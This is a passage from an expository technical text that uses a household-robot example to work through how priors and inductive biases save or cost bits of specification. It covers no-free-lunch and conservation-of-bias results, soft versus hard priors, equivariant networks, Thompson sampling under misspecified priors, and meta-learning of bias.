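The table gives the saving on specifications that the prior covers, but a manufacturer cares about the average over the chores that come up. Let P(x) be how often specification x comes up, Q(x) the prior's weight on it, and U(x) = 1/N the uniform baseline. On specification x, the prior saves log₂ N − log₂(1/Q(x)) bits, which equals log₂(Q(x)/U(x)). Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm splits the average into two parts:

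Σ P(x) log₂(Q(x)/U(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/U(x)) − Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) = D(P‖U) − D(P‖Q)

D is the *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits people supply because the designer built the prior for frequencies Q when tasks come up with frequencies P. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. D(P‖U) is therefore the average number of extra bits that come from treating all specifications as equally likely, and a prior built for Q saves D(P‖U) − D(P‖Q) bits on average.

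Since D(P‖Q) is never negative, the average saving can't exceed D(P‖U), which equals log₂ N − H(P). Here H(P) is the *entropy* of the task distribution, the average of log₂(1/P(x)). It is the number of bits the owner must supply per chore even with the best possible prior, which is P itself. A better prior can bring the saving up to this limit, but the limit rises only if the chores become less varied.

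For example, suppose 90% of chores are spread evenly over 256 favoured specifications and the other 10% evenly over the rest of the million. The entropy is then about 9.7 bits, so the average saving can be at most 10.3 bits. A prior that puts half its weight on the favoured 256 saves 11 bits on each of them and adds one bit to each of the others, for an average saving of 9.8 bits. A prior that puts 99.9% of its weight there saves almost 12 bits on each favoured specification but adds almost ten to each of the others, so the average saving is again 9.8 bits.

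The manufacturer can therefore misjudge the favoured share badly in either direction and lose only half a bit per chore. With a hard prior on the 256, though, the owner can't specify one chore in ten at all. Favouring the wrong 256 specifications is much worse than misjudging the share, because a prior with half its weight on them adds about one bit to nearly every chore instead of saving 9.8.

When P is uniform, the entropy is log₂ N and the ceiling is zero. The average saving becomes −D(U‖Q), which is negative for every prior except the uniform one. For instance, the prior with half its weight on 256 specifications now uses about one extra bit per chore. This is the no-free-lunch result in bits. It differs slightly from Wolpert's version, in which all learners tie, because his theorem doesn't cover code length, just as it doesn't cover squared error. Summed over all specifications, a concentrated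 prior loses more bits where it is wrong than it saves where it is right, so the uniform prior has a small advantage.

Entropy also limits where the classical theorem for supervised learning applies. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) explains that the theorem's worst case is a uniform distribution over inputs, where the learner has to see at least half of all possible inputs. Knowing that the inputs have low Rényi entropy, a relative of H, rules out this case, and the paper proves a version of the theorem for inputs of limited entropy. In the kitchen example, the paper's entropy measures uncertainty about which items turn up, whereas H(P) measures uncertainty about what the owner wants the robot to do.

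### The Famine of Forte

The same arithmetic applies when the robot searches for something instead of waiting for answers. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, considers an algorithm that searches |Ω| items for any of k targets, using an *information resource*, a string of bits that might contain training examples, a map, or scores for the items it tries. He measures success by q, the average probability that a single query hits a target. For blind guessing, this probability is p = k/|Ω|.

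His theorem covers every problem that combines a target set of size k with a resource. Any algorithm has a success probability of q_min or more on at most a fraction p/q_min of these problems. With 100 targets among a million items, p is 1/10,000. If the manufacturer wants each query to succeed at least a tenth of the time, at most one problem in 1,000 meets that requirement.

This follows from Markov's inequality. With the resource fixed, the algorithm's queries, averaged over time and randomness, put a fixed weight on each item, and the weights sum to one. Averaged over all possible sets of 100 targets, a set contains 1/10,000 of this weight. If more than one set in 1,000 contained at least a tenth of the weight, those sets alone would push the average above 1/10,000. The argument works for every resource, so it works for all the combinations together.

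Montañez also expresses the result in bits. An algorithm has an advantage of b bits when its success probability is 2ᵇ times that of blind guessing, and it can have an advantage that large on at most a 2⁻ᵇ share of problems. In the example, a success probability of 0.1 is 1,000 times chance, or about ten bits. This limit is the same as the one for priors and codes because a search algorithm also has only one unit of probability to distribute.

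One of Montañez's applications concerns fitness functions, which score candidates to guide a search. If there is a single target, a fixed fitness function can raise the success probability to q_min for at most 1/q_min possible locations. For q_min = 0.1 that means ten locations, whether the robot is searching a kitchen or a warehouse. Montañez concludes that no "one-size-fits-all" fitness function exists. This is less severe than it sounds, because the probability is per query. If a robot can make 1,000 queries and needs only one to succeed, a per-query probability of 1/1,000 may be enough, and up to 1,000 locations can reach that.

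He also proves that, for any given problem, at most a share p/q_min of all possible search strategies, measured by volume, do well. Robot manufacturers don't pick strategies at random, but one who did would almost certainly pick a poor one.

### Conservation of bias

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) turned this arithmetic into a conservation law. It defines an algorithm's *bias* towards a target set as its average success probability on that set minus the success probability of blind guessing, so an algorithm with no bias towards a target does no better on it than chance. The biases sum to zero over all target sets of the same size.

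Suppose a robot looks for the coffee in four cupboards and opens the first with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Chance is 0.25, so the robot's bias is +0.45 towards the first cupboard and −0.15 towards each of the others. If the coffee and the sugar are in different cupboards and finding either is enough, there are six possible pairs of cupboards. The bias is then +0.3 towards each of the three pairs that include the first cupboard and −0.3 towards each of the three that don't. The biases always sum to zero because each cupboard belongs to the same number of possible target sets.

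Montañez and colleagues write that an algorithm biased towards one target is "equally biased against other targets", which is true of the total bias but not necessarily of the bias against each target. *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (Lauw, Macias and colleagues, 2019) shows that the largest positive bias can be up to (1 − p)/p times the size of the largest negative one, where p is the fraction of all options that are in the target. If a robot has 1,024 options and puts half its probability on one, its bias towards that option is about +0.499 and its bias towards each of the others is about −0.0005, a ratio of 1,023. The loss for each of the other options looks larger in bits, because its probability is roughly halved, and halving a probability loses one bit however small the probability was.

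### What bias does to expressivity

Lauw and colleagues also ask how much an algorithm can vary its choices if it has a strong bias. They take the algorithm's distribution over choices, average it over the datasets or other resources it might receive, and call the entropy of that average the algorithm's *entropic expressivity*. With 1,024 options, expressivity is at most ten bits, and it is zero if the algorithm always makes the same choice.

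They give two upper bounds. The simple one is log₂ |Ω| − 2 × bias². For the robot that puts half its probability on one option, it allows about 9.5 bits, so the bias appears to reduce breadth very little. The sharper bound uses the most even distribution that has the required bias. For the same robot, it takes one bit to specify whether the option is the target and, half the time, about ten more to specify which of the other 1,023 options it is, which averages about 6.0 bits. The table applies both formulas to several levels of bias.

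| Probability on one target | Bits saved on that target | Expressivity allowed, simple bound | Expressivity allowed, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

The simple bound is true but of little use to a designer, because bias can't exceed one and so the bound never reduces expressivity by more than two bits. The sharper bound shows that a moderate preference for the target takes away much less expressivity than certainty does. Raising the target's probability from 1/1,024 to 0.1 saves 6.7 bits on the target, and the robot can keep 9.5 bits of expressivity. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves only one more bit and removes all the remaining expressivity.

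Low expressivity does no harm if the owners' wishes vary just as little. Suppose each owner accepts exactly one loading of the dishwasher, and the robot always delivers it. Across all owners, the robot's choices then have the same entropy as the owners' wishes, H(P). The robot therefore needs H(P) bits of expressivity, and a prior can save at most log₂ N − H(P) bits on average, so the two add up to log₂ N. If half of all owners want the same loading and the rest are spread evenly over the other 1,023, the robot needs 6.0 bits of expressivity, and a prior can save at most 4.0 bits on average.

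A robot that ignores its owners' instructions and picks a loading at random also has the full ten bits of expressivity. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (Bashir, Montañez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this robot from an obedient one by subtracting from expressivity the average entropy of the algorithm's choices once it has its data. The difference, called *distributional capacity*, is the amount of information that passes from the data to the choice. It is zero for the random robot and ten bits for a robot that does exactly as it is told by owners whose wishes are spread evenly over all 1,024 loadings.

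Bias in this literature is also wider than a prior, because it averages over whatever data the algorithm receives. A robot that finds coffee by reading cupboard labels will always open the third cupboard in a house where the coffee is always kept there. By the definitions above, it has maximum bias towards that cupboard and zero expressivity, yet it would do just as well in a house where the coffee label is on a different cupboard. Conservation of bias holds separately for each house, so it doesn't prevent one robot from succeeding in all of them.

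### When a small favourable share is enough

A broad prior can still be useful under the Famine of Forte, even if only one problem in 1,000 can be favourable. The theorem limits the share of all possible problems that can be favourable, but a robot faces only the problems that come up. Suppose the coffee could be in any of four cupboards but is only ever in one of the two beside the kettle, and the robot opens one of those two at random. It succeeds half the time, which is twice the rate of blind guessing. According to the theorem, at most two of the four possible locations can be this favourable. The two cupboards beside the kettle reach that limit, and the robot does well because the coffee is never kept anywhere else.

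The share of problems that favour an algorithm is small whatever the real distribution over problems is, and Montañez presents this result as a direct answer to critics who object to assuming a uniform distribution. But the size of that share doesn't determine how often favourable problems come up. He accepts this when he writes that an expected gain requires the true distribution to lean towards problems that favour the algorithm.

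Montañez and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a similar reply to McDermott, who had argued that no-free-lunch results matter little in practice because people tailor algorithms to particular kinds of problem. The reply is that their bounds concern the share of successful problems, not the average, and also apply to collections that aren't closed under permutation. This is only partly convincing, and McDermott's point about tailoring still stands. The information resources can form any collection, but the Famine of Forte still involves counting every target set of a given size, and that collection is closed. Their bound for a fixed target avoids this count, but it is (p + bias)/q_min, so it loosens whenever the designer has chosen a good bias.

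Montañez's own *information condition* shows what success requires. Averaged over the problems that come up, the success probability satisfies

q ≤ (I(T;F) + D(P_T‖U_T) + 1) / log₂(|Ω|/k)

The denominator is the number of bits needed to locate a target without help. I(T;F) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the resource F reveals about the target set T. D(P_T‖U_T) is the relative entropy from the average-saving formula, here measuring how predictable target sets are in advance. The 1 allows for luck. With 100 targets among a million items, the denominator is 13.3 bits, so the first two terms must total at least 11 bits for a 90% success rate.

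These two terms correspond to the designer's two options. People can supply information about the present task, or the designer can exploit what is predictable about tasks in general. A bit from either source counts equally in the formula, but the formula gives only an upper bound, and a badly designed robot can fail to use the information from both sources.

Accepting some errors reduces the information needed. In Montañez's example, a classifier must label 100 items with at most ten mistakes. By his formula, finding an acceptable set of labels takes about 56 bits instead of 100. (The paper gives 59, which doesn't follow from the formula.) An owner who tolerates a few mistakes about the dishwasher therefore has to specify little more than half as much, even without a prior.

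There is also evidence that a broad prior can be strong on tasks people care about. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares two priors over functions. One, based on a Gaussian kernel, assumes little more than that similar inputs have similar outputs. The other consists of the functions that a large neural network reaches when trained from random starting points. For each task, the paper estimates what share of the functions fitted to the training data also do well on new data. The negative logarithm of that share is the number of bits that a designer still has to supply.

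| Task | Kernel prior | Neural-network prior | Bits saved by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 | 28 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 | 2,530 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 | 2,343 |
| New characters from one example each (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 | 931 |

If the kernel prior is the baseline, functions that gain 2,530 bits can make up at most one part in 2²⁵³⁰ of it. The functions that recognise handwritten digits are in that tiny part, and a single type of network also saves thousands of bits on photographs. It does less well on Omniglot, where it supplies only a third of the bits needed. Boopathy and colleagues explain that a plain network lacks the assumption that a new character should relate to its label in the same way as the examples relate to theirs. By their measure, methods designed for learning from a few examples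 supply between 1,400 and 2,500 bits on this task.

The ordering of the tasks is more reliable than the exact figures. A function with a share of 2⁻²⁵⁶⁸ is too rare to find by sampling, so the researchers fitted a curve to the errors of the functions they did sample and extrapolated far into its tail.

A final reason not to dismiss broad priors is that a robot can carry information from one chore to the next. Suppose the million specifications are divided into 4,096 blocks of 256, and all of a household's chores fall in one block, but the manufacturer doesn't know which. A prior for a single block would save 12 bits per chore if the manufacturer guessed the right block, but the guess would almost certainly be wrong. The manufacturer can instead give the 4,096 block priors equal weight and let the robot update the weights as chores come in. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves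 that such a mixture uses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any one of its members, where w is that member's initial weight. Here that is at most 12 extra bits for the whole sequence of chores, however long it is.

The first chore therefore takes 20 bits, as it would without a prior, and every later one takes eight. A hundred chores take 812 bits instead of 2,000, although the prior started out covering every specification. The exchange rate still holds, because the prior saves 1,188 bits on sequences that stay within a single block, and only one in 2¹¹⁸⁸ of all possible sequences of 100 chores does so. The manufacturer no longer has to guess which specifications will come up, but does have to assume that one household's chores resemble each other, which is often much more likely to be right.

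## Limiting the damage when a task does not fit the prior

Even in a household with similar chores, the owner will eventually want something the manufacturer didn't expect. A hard prior permanently rules out that chore, while a soft prior only means a few more questions than usual. The claim that a prior "hurts elsewhere" could mean either, and the difference matters more than almost anything else about the prior.

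### Keeping some weight in reserve

A manufacturer can soften a hard prior by mixing it with the uniform one. Suppose the manufacturer spreads half the weight over s favoured specifications and the other half over all N. Every specification then has a weight of at least 1/(2N), so identifying it takes at most log₂ N + 1 bits, one more than under the uniform prior. Each favoured specification has a weight of at least 1/(2s), so identifying one takes at most one bit more than under the hard prior.

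The reserve can be any fraction r of the weight, not just half. If the manufacturer spreads it over all N specifications, an unfavoured one needs log₂(1/r) extra bits, and a favoured one loses at most log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits of its saving.

| Weight in reserve | Extra bits on an unfavoured specification | Most bits lost on a favoured one |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.001 |
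| none | cannot be specified | 0 |

A reserve of 1/1,024 adds almost nothing to the number of answers needed for chores that fit. With the previous section's million (2²⁰) specifications, it lets the owner specify any other chore with 30 answers. Saving bits is hardly ever a good enough reason to rule a specification out completely, but one that no owner should be able to choose, such as a grip strong enough to break fingers, should still be ruled out.

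With a reserve of one half, an owner whose chores never fit needs one extra bit per chore under the soft prior, or 100 bits over 100 chores. The manufacturer can avoid this with a second mixture, over whole households, that starts with half the weight on the soft prior and half on the uniform one. The robot updates these weights as chores come in. By the result on mixtures in the previous section, the total is then at most one bit worse than under the better of the two priors, however many chores there are. The owner whose chores never fit therefore needs at most one extra bit in total, and an owner with 95 fitting chores out of 100 still saves at least 1,039 bits with the favoured set of 256, compared with 1,040 under the soft prior alone.

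### Choosing between a narrow and a broad prior

With half the weight in reserve, a narrow prior on 2⁸ specifications saves 11 bits when it fits and loses one when it doesn't. A broad prior on 2¹⁴ saves five and loses one. (Both save one bit less than the hard priors in the earlier coverage table.) If the broad prior fits 95% of chores, it saves 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 1 = 4.7 bits on average. If the narrow prior fits a share f of chores, it saves 11f − (1 − f) = 12f − 1 bits on average. The narrow prior is therefore the better choice when it fits more than 47.5% of chores, even though it covers only a sixty-fourth as many specifications.

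When the narrow set lies inside the broad one, the manufacturer can also use both, giving a third of the weight to the narrow set, a third to the broad set and a third to everything. For any chore, this mixture needs at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 more bits than the best of the three alone. Suppose 47.5% of chores fit the narrow set, another 47.5% fit only the broad one, and 5% fit neither. Either soft prior alone then saves 4.7 bits on average, while the three-way mixture saves about 7.0.

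### Symmetry as a hard prior

Mixing is easy when the prior is a list of weights, but harder when a designer builds an assumption into the structure of a neural network. The most common such assumption is a symmetry. A network is *invariant* to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* if the output changes to match, as when moving a cup ten centimetres to the left makes the robot reach ten centimetres further left. Designers usually achieve this by making parts of the network share parameters. The network then doesn't need examples of cups in every position, but it can't learn to break the symmetry, however much data it is trained on.

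*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways in which a network's symmetry can relate to a task. Its example is a network that reads digits and treats an image and its upside-down version as the same. For a 0 this symmetry is *correct*, because an upside-down 0 is still a 0. For a 6 it is *incorrect*, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. For a 4 it is *extrinsic*, because an upside-down 4 isn't a digit and never appears in the data. The same symmetry can therefore be correct for some inputs and incorrect for others.

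An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error. Suppose a robot has to put each pan on shelf A or shelf B, and its symmetry forces it to treat a certain group of pans alike. If 70% of the pans in that group belong on A and 30% on B, the robot does best by putting them all on A, which is wrong 30% of the time. If the group makes up 40% of all pans and the symmetry is correct for the rest, the overall error is at least 12%. The theorem's bound is the sum of these minority shares over all groups, weighted by group size. An otherwise flexible network can reach the bound, but more training can't reduce the error below it.

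A similar bound holds for numerical outputs, where the mean squared error is at least the variance within each group. If half the cups in a group need a grip of two newtons and half need six, the best single answer is four newtons, which gives a mean squared error of four.

The experiments came close to these predictions. Wang and colleagues tested a network that ignores quarter turns and reflections on printed digits. The network should confuse 6 and 9 half the time, and these digits make up a fifth of the data, so its accuracy should be at most 90%. It scored 92.5%, and the researchers suggest it exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 isn't exactly a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network scored 96.6%. On the digit 6 alone, the first network scored 63% and the ordinary one 95%.

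They also trained a simulated robot arm on a mixture of two tasks. In the stacking task, mirroring the scene mirrors the correct movement, so mirror symmetry is correct. In the sorting task, the arm must push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, whichever side each starts on, so the symmetry is incorrect. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the symmetric network can succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time, or 80% when c is 60%. Its measured success followed this limit closely as the mixture changed, while the ordinary network's success stayed about the same.

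Such a robot may also misjudge the cause of its errors. In the shelf example, it could report 70% confidence in A and be right 70% of the time, so the owner would seem inconsistent when the real cause is that the network can't distinguish the pans. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, found that this confusion between noise in the data and a fault in the model gets worse when the symmetry doesn't match the task, and that the mismatch can also make a network's stated confidence less accurate. This is a problem for any robot that is supposed to ask for help when it is unsure.

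### When an imperfect symmetry still helps

Building in a symmetry can help even when the symmetry does not fit the data exactly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict, from two pictures of three toy ducks, which of eight angles the ducks had turned by. Seen from directly above, turning the ducks is the same as turning the picture. They then broke this match, for instance by tilting the camera. This made the symmetry extrinsic, meaning that a rotated picture no longer looked like anything in the data. The network with the built-in symmetry still beat an ordinary one, especially when there were few training examples.

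One variant reversed the angle's sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which made the symmetry incorrect. Reversing the sign makes no difference for two of the eight angles (no turn and a half turn), and for the other six the symmetric network can be right only half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

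With a tilted camera, the symmetric agent also outperformed all the baselines on five simulated robot manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a block in a bowl. Its performance fell as the camera moved from directly overhead to a low angle, with the largest drop between 30 and 15 degrees. Randomly mirroring the camera image made the symmetry incorrect, and the agent then barely learned.

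The 2023 paper shows that an extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace have slightly different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurs in the data. The ordinary network can tell left from right directly and succeeds 99.5% of the time. The symmetric network can tell them apart only by learning which shades belong to which side, and it succeeds 71.5% of the time. An extrinsic symmetry can therefore hide the easiest clue, even though it implies nothing false about any input the robot will meet. Wang and colleagues leave open how to predict whether it will help or hurt, so for now the designer has to test it.

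### Turning a symmetry into a preference

A designer who isn't sure about a symmetry can build it in as a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends this for machine learning in general, arguing that designers should let a network represent any solution but make it favour some over others. His simplest example fits a curve with a polynomial of order 15 and penalises the higher-order terms more heavily. The fit is a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses the higher-order terms when they don't. Across three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomial matched or beat plain polynomials of orders 2 and 15.

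For symmetries, Wilson cites *residual pathway priors*, a method that adds an unconstrained route through the network and discourages its use. When the symmetry was exact, as with the rotation of molecules, this soft constraint often worked as well as a hard one, and the network needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. The soft constraint did much better than the hard one when the symmetry was approximate or absent.

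Symmetries are often approximate or absent. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that real-world data rarely have as much symmetry as strict equivariance assumes. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) raises the same concern about control tasks, where a symmetry may hold in some situations and fail in others. For example, a robot arm can mirror its movements in the middle of a room but not next to a wall.

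The theory also suggests that a soft prior only slightly weakens the guarantee for rules it disfavors. Wilson uses a more general form of the earlier bound on overfitting, which replaces K ln 2 with ln(1/P), where P is the rule's prior weight. A one-bit penalty halves P. For the earlier example of a 500-bit rule and 20,000 examples, this raises the 9.4-point bound by less than 0.01 points. For a 20-bit rule and 100 examples, it raises the bound from 30.4 to 31.0 points. If a hard prior excludes a rule, P is zero and the bound gives no guarantee for that rule.

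Wilson also calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. This is persuasive for prediction but goes too far for robots, because a manufacturer may want a speed limit near children that no data can override. A soft symmetry also often takes more computing time than a hard one, because the network has to compute the unconstrained path as well.

### Acting on a wrong prior

A bit count is the same whether the owner gives an answer before the robot starts or after it has broken three glasses, so it leaves out everything that goes wrong before anyone notices the mismatch. In the extreme case, the fork-washing robot's prior added fewer than eight bits on any environment, yet the robot never learned anything else. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that the same kind of prior can trap AIXI even in a *bandit* problem, where an agent chooses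 repeatedly among the same few actions and can always go back to one it has neglected.

Thompson sampling explores more, but it rarely draws an improbable hypothesis to act on. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) constructs a bandit problem where this lowers the agent's reward. Safe actions earn 1/2 on average, and a risky action may earn 3/4. The agent's prior gives each risky action only a 1/T² probability of being good, where T is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds and five risky actions, the agent has at most a 5/10,000 chance of picking a risky action in a given round, and so at most a 5% chance of ever picking one. If one of them is good, the agent nearly always loses about a quarter of a point per round. An owner could correct this prior by supplying about 13 bits of information, which the agent would almost never discover on its own.

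Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyzed how loss depends on the prior in the simplest case, with two actions and two possible accounts of their rewards. They measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. If the prior gives the true account a small weight p, worst-case regret after T rounds is proportional to √(T/p). If p is close to one, it is proportional to √((1 − p)T). They also proved matching lower bounds, so these rates are exact up to constant factors. Halving p adds one bit to the specification but multiplies worst-case regret by about 1.4. Reducing p from 1/2 to 1/100 adds fewer than six bits and makes worst-case regret about seven times as large.

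Many household tasks are too short for the robot to recover from a bad start. People often defend imperfect priors by saying that any positive weight on the truth is enough, because the agent will find it eventually. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that this tells us little about an agent that makes only a handful of decisions per task. They consider an agent that uses Thompson sampling for H decisions with the wrong prior, and they compare it with one that uses the right prior. If rewards for different actions differ by at most B, the expected loss is at most

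2 × H² × ε × B

Here ε is the *total variation distance* between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the robot makes ten decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, it loses at most two of a possible ten points.

The horizon is squared because the limits on both the probability of a changed choice and the resulting loss grow with H. At each decision, the wrong prior changes the robot's choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average, so the probability that it has changed any choice by the end is at most 2Hε. If a choice changes, every decision could go worse, for a total loss of up to H × B. Multiplying the two gives the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, so no general guarantee can avoid the square.

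This guarantee is useful only at small distances, because no robot can lose more than H × B in total, and the bound reaches that maximum once ε is 1/(2H). For ten decisions, that is a distance of 0.05. The soft priors above are much further from the truth. If 95% of chores fall evenly in the broad set and the rest fall evenly outside it, the prior with half its weight in reserve is at a distance of about 0.44. It adds at most one bit per chore, but the bound on lost reward is useless for two or more decisions. The robot may still do well, but a small number of extra bits doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward.

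The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it can hold even when the robot fails households that need rare tasks. A hard prior that omits the rarest 1% of tasks but is otherwise correct is only 0.01 from the truth, even if the robot fails completely on that 1%.

In simulations, performance depended heavily on the details of the prior. In one simulation, each task had six actions and ten decisions, and the rewards for some actions tended to rise and fall together. Agents that learned a prior from earlier tasks soon outperformed an agent with a fixed, wrong prior. An agent that learned both the average rewards and the correlations performed almost as well as one with the correct prior, while an agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower.

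A correct prior wasn't always enough. In another simulation, four of the 20 actions quickly revealed which task the agent faced but never earned much reward. Thompson sampling never chose them, even with the correct prior, because it only takes actions that might be the best. An agent that looked one step ahead chose them immediately and did much better. For a household robot, asking the owner a question is an action of this kind. However, the look-ahead agent has a weaker worst-case guarantee, because small changes in the prior can affect its actions more. With the settings used here, the guarantee is 4,600 times weaker by the paper's formula.

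The bound from Simchowitz and colleagues also holds for hard priors that exclude the truth, but it is useful only when the excluded tasks are rare and the agent makes few decisions. Researchers know much less about an agent's long-run behaviour when its hard prior excludes the task. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls Thompson sampling's behaviour in such cases poorly understood and begins with a problem that has only two actions. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors, which make the agent try every action often enough. A manufacturer that builds in a strong prior to save its customers work therefore can't rely on those guarantees.

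### Removing an assumption to see whether it fits

Designers don't always know which assumptions they have built in, particularly when they inherit settings that worked for somebody else. They can test an assumption directly by replacing it with something the agent can adjust for itself and comparing the two versions on old and new tasks. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) did this in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the hand-made rules that researchers then used for Atari video games. Their method is still current, although the agents they tested are long out of date.

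One study built an agent with four adaptive components and trained it on 57 games, with eight runs per game. It then replaced one component at a time with the usual hand-made rule.

| What the component controls | Hand-made rule | Adaptive replacement | Result on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to keep up an action | Always repeat it four times | The agent chooses, up to six times | Adaptive almost as good |
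| How much future rewards count | A fixed discount | A discount adjusted during training | Adaptive slightly better |
| The size of rewards | Cut to between −1 and 1 | Rescaled by their running average and spread | Hand-made clearly better |
| What the agent sees | Small grey images, four at a time | Full-size colour images and a network with memory | Adaptive better |

Even on the games they were made for, three of the four rules therefore had little or no advantage over a component that adjusts itself. Cutting rewards was the only rule that kept a clear advantage, but it changes the goal. An agent that gets one point for any success tries to succeed often, even when rarer successes are worth more. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this happens to be a good approximation in many Atari games. In some others, such as *Centipede*, it left the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

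An agent with no discount did very badly overall, and so did one that learned from rewards without rescaling them. The agent needed some way to handle both discounting and differences in reward size. The problem with a bad rule was therefore that it was fixed, and deleting it without a replacement would have made things worse.

The researchers then trained the fully adaptive agent and one with all the hand-made rules on 28 simulated control tasks, without further tuning. The adaptive agent did much better on average and was rarely worse on any single task. On average, it even beat an older agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the older agent did better on a few of them.

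The comparison on control tasks doesn't show which rule caused the loss, because the researchers changed all of them at once. Clipping rewards can't have directly caused it, since rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1. The loss must have come from the other rules or from the lack of rescaling. A robot manufacturer could learn more by replacing one assumption at a time and testing each version on chores that weren't used in the design. If a robot that doesn't assume mirror symmetry needs a few more examples to learn to stack cups but can now lay a table, the manufacturer has found a mismatch and knows how many extra examples the fix requires.

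## Counting the tasks needed to repay the design

The design cost comes first, and the savings come later, a few bits at a time. A simple division gives the break-even number:

break-even number = design cost / average saving per task

Both quantities must be in the same unit, and the average saving must include the tasks on which the prior adds bits.

Of the two soft priors from the previous section, the narrow one saves 11 bits when it fits and loses one when it doesn't, so if it fits 60% of chores, it saves 6.2 bits on average. The broad one saves 4.7 bits. The table's figures for design effort are invented.

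| | Narrow prior | Broad prior |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost | 3,100 bits | 9,400 bits |
| Average saving per task | 6.2 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Break-even number | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
| Net result after 300 tasks | −1,240 bits | −7,990 bits |
| Net result after 3,000 tasks | +15,500 bits | +4,700 bits |

If both priors are used on the same tasks, the narrow one always does better, because it takes fewer bits to design and saves more. The broad one can do better only if it is used on more tasks. Suppose there are ten kinds of household, and each kind supplies 300 tasks. A narrow prior made for one kind is of little use to the others, since it adds more bits than it saves when it fits fewer than one chore in twelve. If each kind had its own narrow prior, each prior would lose 1,240 bits overall. A single broad prior used on all 3,000 tasks would gain 4,700 bits.

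The result reverses when each kind of household supplies enough tasks. At 2,000 tasks per kind, ten narrow priors gain 93,000 bits and the broad one gains 84,600. The gains are equal at 1,440 tasks per kind. With these figures, the broad prior gains more when there are many kinds of household and each supplies few tasks.

In practice, the manufacturer pays for design in wages, so it has to convert that cost to compare it with the answers saved. Suppose the narrow prior takes 1,000 hours of engineering, and an owner takes five seconds to answer a yes/no question. Saving 6.2 answers then spares the owner 31 seconds per task. If an hour of the owner's time is worth as much as an hour of the engineer's, the design repays its cost after about 116,000 tasks. One household will never do that many, but a thousand robots need only do 116 tasks each. Anything that lets owners specify a task in less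 time reduces the saving and so raises the break-even number.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned many chores can work out what they have in common, so the manufacturer doesn't have to write the prior by hand. Much of the design work is then gathering data. Jonathan Baxter analysed how much data this takes in a series of papers that began in the mid-1990s, although the online copies carry later dates. The fullest account is *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000.

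In Baxter's model, an *environment* is a collection of tasks and how often each one comes up. The learner starts with a family of candidate biases, each of which limits it to a particular set of rules. It receives some examples from each of n tasks. For every candidate bias, it finds the allowed rule that best fits each task's examples and averages the remaining errors over the tasks. It keeps the bias with the lowest average and uses it on new tasks. If the tasks are to recognise different handwritten characters, a good bias might allow only rules that ignore small rotations and shifts, because these don't matter for any character.

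Baxter's main application is a neural network whose lower layers turn the input into a few features. All tasks share these layers, and each task adds a small output layer of its own. If the shared layers have W adjustable numbers and each output layer has about k, then n tasks have about W + nk numbers to set, or k + W/n per task. Baxter proves that on the order of k + W/n examples per task are enough. The general form is a + b/n, where a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how large the set of possible features is.

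Suppose a = 10 and b = 1,000, and ignore constant factors.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
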